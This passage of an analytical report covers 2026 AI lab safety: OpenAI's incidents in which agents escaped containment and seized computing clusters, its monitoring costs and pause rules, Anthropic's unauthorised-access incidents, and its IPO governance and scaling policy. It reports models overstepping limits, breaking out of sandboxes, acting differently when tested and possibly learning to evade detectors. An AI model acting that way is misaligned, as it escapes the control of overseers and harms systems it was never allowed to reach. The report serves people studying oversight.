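An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected it, plus any time it ran undetected. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to controlling several computing clusters, so stopping them after an hour would have prevented much of the damage, but an hour may be too long for a faster model.

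The change in the default may matter more than the time limit. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule gives an engineer who pauses an expensive run over a false alarm some protection against an impatient colleague. OpenAI's August text leaves the pause to staff, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic. Later that month, the company said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

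The system had an early test on 20 September, when a model in a restricted environment contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI detected the problem quickly, as it intended, but if the alert had the highest priority, someone should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

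OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that gave them tools. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August measures had been insufficient. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the known escapes to a few models and to flawed testing procedures in May and June, which OpenAI had since dropped. That explanation does not fit the September escape, which happened under the new procedures.

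Days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a detailed, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Requiring one would make developers decide whether to proceed before the run starts, when stopping costs less. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

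### What the 20 percent covers

OpenAI puts the cost of its new system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This is not 20 percent of all the company's compute. If a quarter of its compute goes to inference that it monitors, the overhead is

25% × 20% = 5% of total compute.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares and gives the cost in dollars for a company that spends $50bn a year on compute, roughly OpenAI's commitment for 2026.

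| Share of compute monitored | Overhead as share of all compute | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $1bn |
| 25% | 5% | $2.5bn |
| 50% | 10% | $5bn |
| 100% | 20% | $10bn |

The last row is a theoretical maximum, because much of a company's compute does not go to inference. Even in reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, but adjusting the model afterwards is not. If the attempts take 60 percent of a run's compute, monitoring adds 12 percent to the cost of the run. The new requirements do not cover pretraining, which involves no tools.

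eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* exaggerated the figure by describing the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference, it would need 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of work, so monitoring would take up a sixth of the total.

Chen said OpenAI had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training toward safety. If all of that had gone to monitoring, it could have covered 25 to 50 percent of the company's compute. But in an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Altman said OpenAI had shifted compute to alignment research as well as to monitoring. OpenAI therefore probably monitors a smaller share, unless it found chips for monitoring elsewhere.

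Both men's remarks are company statements that outsiders can't check. But if Chen's figure is right, a public failure led OpenAI to move more compute toward safety in two months than it seems to have moved in ten months under its 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute.

### Costs that favour large companies

A company pays some monitoring costs only once, however many agents it runs. These include designing the detectors, building secure sandboxes and writing the rules for responding to an alert. Staffing a round-the-clock rota is also largely a fixed cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person available at all times takes a little over four people working 40 hours each. Doing this for three teams takes about 13 people, whether they receive one alert a month or one a day.

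The computing cost of monitoring grows with use, because each extra hour of agent work needs checking. Suppose two companies each spend an assumed $150m a year on engineers and other fixed monitoring costs, and each monitors a quarter of its compute at OpenAI's 20 percent rate.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual compute budget | $50bn | $1bn |
| Fixed monitoring cost | $150m | $150m |
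| Cost that grows with use | $2.5bn | $50m |
| Total as share of compute budget | 5.3% | 20% |

The small company pays nearly four times as much for monitoring per dollar of compute as the large one. In practice it might spend less by buying monitoring software, using fewer agents or accepting weaker protection. Further growth would lower the large company's monitoring cost per dollar of compute only slightly, because about 94 percent of that cost rises with use.

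A company can reduce the variable part of its monitoring costs by screening activity with simple detectors and using more powerful investigators only on what they flag. Suppose the detectors use 5 units of compute for every 100 units of agent work and flag a tenth of that work. If the investigators use 1.5 units for each flagged unit, they add 15 units, for a total of 20. If better detectors used the same amount of compute but flagged only a twentieth of the work, the total would fall to 12.5. OpenAI says its actual costs vary substantially between training and evaluation workloads, and it has not published a breakdown like this one.

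The need for human review also grows with use, and review can be harder to expand than computing power. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each environment the software flagged. Problems accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them, and some reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings as false alarms. Buying more chips would not have solved this, at least until the company trusted AI to make the final decision.

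### Who pays

OpenAI says it will not pass the monitoring cost on to customers. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson told The Register the cost comes from internal research. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit before 2030, so investors will pay for monitoring in the meantime. Monitoring also leaves some researchers with fewer chips for their training runs.

eWeek argues that the extra computing will squeeze OpenAI's margins. That is true of the operating margin, which includes research costs, but less so of the gross margin, which leaves them out. This could make the spending easier to defend before a listing, since investors often accept high research costs from a growing company. But managers could also cut it without customers noticing any change in the product.

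The pauses also cost money. At $50bn a year, two weeks of compute costs about $1.9bn, and OpenAI owes much of that whether or not it uses the chips. The August pause wasted much less than that, because it affected only some training and OpenAI could use at least some of the chips for other work. The company still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause also risked delaying the release of its next models.

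Weak monitoring is expensive too. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A Senate investigation followed. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid another such incident, even if it cares only about revenue. But it may not act until a first incident has shown how much one costs.

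### How Anthropic responded

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The tests took place in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident on 4 August.

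Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments remained paused. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to strengthen its sandboxes and introduce real-time monitoring (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

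The two companies chose different ways to stop an agent:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training paused in July and August | two weeks for the latest models intended for release | several weeks for higher-risk environments |
| Response to a serious alert | staff pause the activity if they can't clear the alert in 30 minutes | software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
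| Published cost of monitoring | about 20% of monitored inference compute | no figure in its August account |

Automatic blocking can prevent an action that OpenAI's staff might not learn about until half an hour later. It will sometimes end a harmless task by mistake, but losing one test usually does little harm. Blocking during training may also teach a model to evade the detector, because the model earns rewards only when it avoids detection. Anthropic says it modified the detector to avoid encouraging this. OpenAI's rule leaves more room for human judgement, which helps when an alarm is ambiguous, but the rule failed to stop the tests in May and June.

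Days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic then disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some training for several weeks. Both statements can be true because Anthropic never stopped all training, but readers of the first would not have guessed that training had slowed.

Anthropic had also begun a large security effort before any of the incidents became public. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet specific criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

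Assuming an engineer costs $1m a year, moving 150 of them for three months costs about $38m, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter. The features customers did not get and the research that was delayed were probably a larger loss. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to move the engineers, because it sells to businesses that trust it with their data.

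In April Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of them, including tasks that a model could cheat on. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's released models misbehaved less. The experiment suggests that training on bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour. It does not show how much the April freeze helped, because Anthropic chose unusually bad environments.

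### Commercial pressure or oversight

Both companies monitored some of their AI systems before the summer. OpenAI monitored its coding agents, and Anthropic had been building tools to detect bad behaviour in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Neither monitored tests of its own models as closely. Anthropic wrote that its spring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Both companies began monitoring tests comprehensively after the incidents.

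An innocent explanation is that people assumed a model could do no harm during a test. The companies turned off safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on the sandbox to contain them. Tests of dangerous abilities are also part of safety work, so a safety-minded employee might be reluctant to stop one. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI's staff were not protecting a launch or a sales target when they let the evaluation continue in June. That differs from the flattering ChatGPT update, where managers knew that users preferred the model that testers doubted.

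Commercial pressure could still explain why the monitoring had gaps. OpenAI already had some of the necessary technology in its coding product, where customers could see the results. It found that the product's safeguards would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI had a broader system running within about a month of the break-in becoming public. The earlier gap was probably due more to priorities than to technical ability, since checking every agent would have taken chips from training.

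Anthropic gives clearer evidence that speed was a problem. It knew before the incidents that it was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It responded by slowing down in April, but it had already let a backlog grow. A company racing to improve its models has strong reasons to let that happen, though Anthropic has not said that competition was the cause. Neither company has said that it limited monitoring to save money, but a company that did so would have little reason to disclose it.

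Both companies have asked outside groups to review the incidents. Outside reactions to OpenAI's pause were fairly positive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who had voted to dismiss Altman, welcomed it. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said its duration would depend partly on market pressure. OpenAI's sales fell well short of its plans that autumn, which gave it a reason to move chips back to training or to customers. OpenAI does not publish the share of its compute that it monitors, so it could reduce that share without anyone outside the company knowing.

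## Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It can no longer keep most of its accounts private, as OpenAI can until it sells shares to the public. The filing and its later amendments show in unusual detail what a frontier AI company earns and owes, and who inside it could turn down a profitable launch.

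Investors were keen to buy. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they opened 34 percent higher, at about $111, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). By the end of the second day they had fallen to $88.91. Anthropic (2026) put the total sale at $119.5bn, including $26bn of shares that seven technology companies bought privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn of this. The rest goes to fees and to existing shareholders who sold.

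### Sales, costs and a loss on paper

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 and more than that in the third quarter alone. The table uses figures from the amended filing, as given in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| | Jan–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
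|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| As share of revenue | −35% | +8% | −3% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter but only 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Even the slower rate would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600m. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'.

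Costs grew faster than sales, with compute and infrastructure rising from $5.56bn to an estimated $10bn. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $5bn on compute rented under short contracts, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2bn non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

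Anthropic is in a much stronger cash position than OpenAI, which expected to use up $45bn of cash in 2026. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half was positive, at $3.9bn. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised a total of $141bn from investors and still had $131bn on hand before the listing.

Yet Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half. Like most of OpenAI's net loss in 2025, nearly all of it came from a rise in the value of investors' claims on the company. In Anthropic's case these were convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $100m on a note that will convert into a million shares, each worth $100 at the time. If the shares rise to $500, the company owes the investor shares worth $500m and records a loss of $400m. The loss is large because investors think the company is doing well. Revaluing the notes also produced most of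 a $23.3bn net loss in the third quarter. Amazon's notes became shares when Anthropic went public, so they no longer need revaluing.

### What $895bn of commitments requires

Because short-term compute is expensive, Anthropic has signed long contracts. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4bn over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Google's cloud business alone is due $121.3bn. Mowshowitz had estimated the total at roughly $800bn a week earlier, before Anthropic published its figure.

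About $70.7bn of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in $67.8bn over those twelve months, slightly less than it owes. The next table shows how much easier the payments become if sales grow.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, Oct 2026–Sept 2027 | Commitments due, as share of revenue |
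|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68bn | 104% |
| 10% | $87bn | 82% |
| 25% | $122bn | 58% |
| 47% (as in the third quarter) | $195bn | 36% |

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic a little under 60 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. To keep that share steady, Anthropic would need to increase revenue by about 25 percent a quarter, roughly half its latest quarterly growth rate. This estimate is rough because Anthropic will also buy compute outside these contracts, and some of the payments may be for equipment it will use for years.

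After that first year, about $825bn remains. If it fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $82bn a year. With compute still at 60 percent of revenue, it would need annual sales of nearly $140bn, about twice the current rate. If the payments were spread over twenty years instead, Anthropic would need annual sales of about $70bn, which it has almost reached. Competition could make either target harder to reach by pushing down prices.

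Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale raised this to about $264bn. That is more than three times its commitments for the first year, but less than a third of its total commitments. The other $630bn or so has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. If Anthropic ordered too much computing capacity, it might be able to rent out the excess while chips are scarce, but in a general slowdown other AI companies would be trying to do the same.

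Several of the suppliers Anthropic owes money to are also shareholders. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. One of them, Broadcom, supplies equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and has now bought about $1bn of shares. Google invested about $10bn, part of the $20bn in financing it had already offered. The suppliers' new shares carry no votes in ordinary matters, so they can't vote against delaying a launch. Their influence comes from contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that having these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

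### Who has the votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel". The company has five classes of share, three of which carry no right to profits and exist only to give their holders a vote.

| Class | Holder | What the holder can vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
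| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed how much the duties of such a corporation's directors differ from those of an ordinary company's directors. The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, explains that the court expects directors of ordinary companies to focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while directors of a public benefit corporation "must balance"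 it with other interests. The ruling should help Anthropic's directors defend a costly delay, though it doesn't require them to order one.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. Anthropic's outside lawyers described the original plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), under which a group of experts in AI and ethics would gain the power to elect a board majority over time. The trust has held its four seats since February 2026. It has places for five trustees, who may have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors.

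At the time of the filing, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four is known mainly for that field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

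The trust's right to fill four board seats also gives it less control while one is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's directors resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October, about five months later. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

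The founders' single share gives them a majority in every general vote, including the election of the other three directors. They each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, or around a tenth of the company between all seven. Each has promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would not reduce their control. If most of the founders can't agree how to use the single share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors could decide the outcome. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

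KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to replace the whole board. The trust's share does not expire.

However, the trust's powers are not permanent. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the arrangement. Mowshowitz reports that under the new structure, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees have their own class of share for votes on certain protections in the charter. Public investors can't win a general vote without the founders, so the people best placed to overrule the trust are now current or former Anthropic staff.

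### Who could stop a profitable but unsafe release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in billions of dollars, and some of its staff think the model is too dangerous to sell. Before each release, a group called the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The team's findings may lead Anthropic to delay the model or restrict who can use it, but they don't determine what Anthropic decides.

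Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the release plan can go ahead. But if the case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar dangers, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

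This exception covers the excuse that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use, but not the case where a chief executive concludes that the model is safe enough. The exception is also part of a policy that Anthropic wrote for itself, which is easier to change than a charter.

| Who | How they could stop the release | Who could get around them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Reject the risk assessment or release plan | The board, which supervises them |
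| Board | Tell managers to wait, or replace the chief executive | The trust or the founders, by changing the directors they elect |
| Trust | Withhold approval where the policy requires it, or replace its four directors | The founders and employees together |
| Outside shareholders | Sue if someone breaks the trust agreement | Nearly anyone, unless they own a very large stake |

The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes, but only in a narrow sense. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic has to warn them before certain actions, such as giving a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them time to object.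 But replacing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's equivalent committee can halt a release, but published descriptions of Anthropic's committee include no explicit power to do so. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier said he hadn't seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such decisions to the board.

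Outside shareholders are the weakest check. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic is worth around $1.5tn and much of its stock is non-voting, so that stake could be worth close to $100bn. Trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting the threshold.

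These arrangements work well if the chief executive wants to delay a model over investors' objections, because investors can't remove him. They are much less certain to stop him from launching a model when others in the company object. That depends on whether directors are willing to overrule him and how soon they learn of the problem.

Sharma suggests that boards should ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve any launch. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5bn, including the $2bn for donations that used no cash. So even with no revenue for three months, Anthropic would use about $15.5bn, or 6 percent of its reserves. It would actually use less, because customers would keep paying for existing models. Anthropic can easily afford a delay, at least for now. The greater harm would be losing customers to a rival, which could leave it with less revenue when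 later commitments fall due.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

The S-1 opens with a letter in which the founders recall holding back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". That model was Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected users in the spring of 2026. The founders imply to prospective shareholders that this could happen again. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had already suggested that Anthropic's legal duties might lead some investors to pay less for its shares.

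Other parts of the filing are more cautious. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He concludes that Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The company has been blunter elsewhere, warning, according to Reuters, that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. The milder tone here isn't surprising, since a prospectus is partly a sales document. But shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives Anthropic a reason to be frank about what safety might cost them.

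Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. Weeks later, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Investors who relied on the filing might reasonably have expected no such delay.

Anthropic is selling shares on the prospect of AI that improves AI, which its own safety rules treat as a reason for more caution. In Mowshowitz's account, the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", which means using its models to do the research that produces better models. Anthropic expects to lose to competitors if it fails to do this. Rijo reports that the company added in its amended filing that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety framework defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching that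 point triggers extra safety requirements.

The filing is more open about monitoring. According to Gadinis, it warns that Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them, and that the company may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. These warnings are consistent with what Anthropic disclosed about its models' break-ins over the summer. Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's approach, because the people who run a company often hide its failures and no share structure can stop them.

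The S-1 gives no separate figure for safety spending, so shareholders can't tell how much it costs them, and people worried about AI can't judge whether it is enough.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic risked revenue for a principle before it went public. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a label can lose a company more than a single military contract, because other military suppliers may avoid its products.

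Courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a different law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the dispute was unresolved when Anthropic listed its shares.

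This is better evidence than a promise, because Anthropic kept its limits after learning that they could be expensive. But it made that decision in favourable conditions. Its third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier, with or without the Pentagon's business. Keeping the limits may also have helped it attract other customers and recruits, which would reduce the cost.

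The dispute showed that Anthropic's leaders were willing to turn down a powerful customer, but withholding a model from every customer while rivals sold something similar would cost the company far more. The dispute also did not test whether the trust or the board could restrain the chief executive, because Amodei's company was the one refusing.

### Staff shares and a resignation

In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned before his equity had vested. Employees usually earn company shares over several years and lose any unvested shares if they leave early. Coxon said that competition would force AI companies to cut corners on safety, but that Anthropic had not yet done so.

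Coxon's departure cost him money, so he probably believed what he said. But his warning was a prediction, and he also said that Anthropic had not cut corners so far, which counts in the company's favour. One resignation is also weak evidence of how many colleagues agree with him. Some who share his fears may think they can do more good by staying, while others may be waiting for their shares to vest, and outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart.

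The listing changes these incentives in two ways. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who can turn shares into cash is freer to quit in protest, or to object and risk dismissal. But staff can also now see every day what bad news costs them. Someone whose shares were worth $5m when trading opened had about $4m by the following evening. If a safety delay had a similar effect on the price, the employees arguing for it would lose money too.

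When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and many of them stood to lose a lucrative share sale. Anthropic's employees, unlike OpenAI's, have a formal vote on some of the rules that protect the trust. Their voting shares pay nothing, but many of them also own ordinary stock. In a serious conflict between the trust and the founders, they could be deciding whether to overrule trustees whose plans would make the employees poorer. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission and might side with the trust anyway. The $2bn charge for matching donations suggests that a good number plan to give much of their money away.

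### For and against founder control

The main argument for the founders' share is that it protects them from investors who want faster growth. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* gives this as its purpose. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Amodei owns only about 2 percent of the company. Without the special share, he would have little defence against a campaign by large shareholders. If Anthropic held back another model and its share price halved, investors could sell their shares or complain, but they couldn't replace the people who made the decision.

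Such arrangements are common. Of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to data that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Technology companies with multiple share classes have also produced better returns in their first three years than those with one. Those returns may reassure investors, but they don't show how such arrangements affect safety.

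The argument against founder control is that it would give the founders the same protection if they became careless. According to the S-1, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The trust is supposed to hold the founders accountable instead, but they helped choose its first members. Frazier calls choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, also sits on the board committee that receives advance notice of new trustees. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill such a committee, but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder.

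The founders still have a financial interest in the company despite their pledges. At the offer price, each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20bn, so each would keep about $4bn after giving away 80 percent. A founder who wants to give as much as possible to good causes also has a reason to want a high share price, perhaps a stronger one than someone who already has more than enough to live on.

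Ordinary shareholders might not protect the public any better. They would bear some of the loss from a disaster that ruined Anthropic, but much less of the loss from one that mainly hurt other people. In most disputes over whether to delay a product, they would probably want it sold. Taking away their votes therefore removes more pressure to hurry than pressure to be careful. It does reduce accountability, because if the founders are wrong about a danger, only the trust's directors can readily correct them, and nobody has yet seen those directors do so.

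Control over votes also doesn't reduce the compute commitments. Google's shares carry no votes, so it can't vote against a delay, but Anthropic still owes it $121.3bn for cloud services. If growth slows, suppliers and landlords can insist on being paid, whereas investors who bought shares at $83 have no right to get their money back. The founders have protected themselves well against impatient shareholders, but they have signed contracts that will require them to keep selling more.

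## Anthropic's commitment to pause, and its training delay of November 2026

Anthropic's founders can outvote impatient shareholders, but they still face competition. In September 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, mainly because it expected competitors to continue anyway. In November, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had delayed training its next model without waiting for other companies to do the same.

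### The promise of 2023

The first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required Anthropic to have safeguards against misuse and theft in place before it went further. If it didn't, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

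Suppose tests showed that a new model could help a biology student make a dangerous weapon, and that people could easily bypass the filters meant to prevent this. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to fix the filters before training a more capable model, even if OpenAI released an equally dangerous model that week.

Anthropic made this promise in 2023, when it was easy to make because the company had few customers to disappoint and no public shareholders. A company can't know in advance how much it will want to break a commitment.

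Anthropic loosened some of the details over the next two years. In October 2024 it kept its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than well. In May 2025 it narrowed its main security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model.

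### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the old version committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

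| | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause until they catch up | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Requirements for future models | A list of safeguards for each level | A strong argument that the risk is contained, as a recommendation for the industry |
| Safety goals | Conditions for going ahead | A public roadmap of goals, explicitly "not hard commitments" |
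| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one company stopped to build safeguards and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

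The new policy still contains promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon follow | Delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
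| Every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained | Match their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which still had an appendix on competitors. The appendix makes two promises to delay, one that applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead and one that applies only if its competitors are all careful. Neither covers the most likely case, in which several companies are within a few months of each other and one of them is careless.

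Anthropic may be close to the threshold for a highly capable model. In November the nonprofit METR, which Anthropic had let examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that much of the acceleration came from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold use different baselines, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

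### Whether Anthropic broke its word

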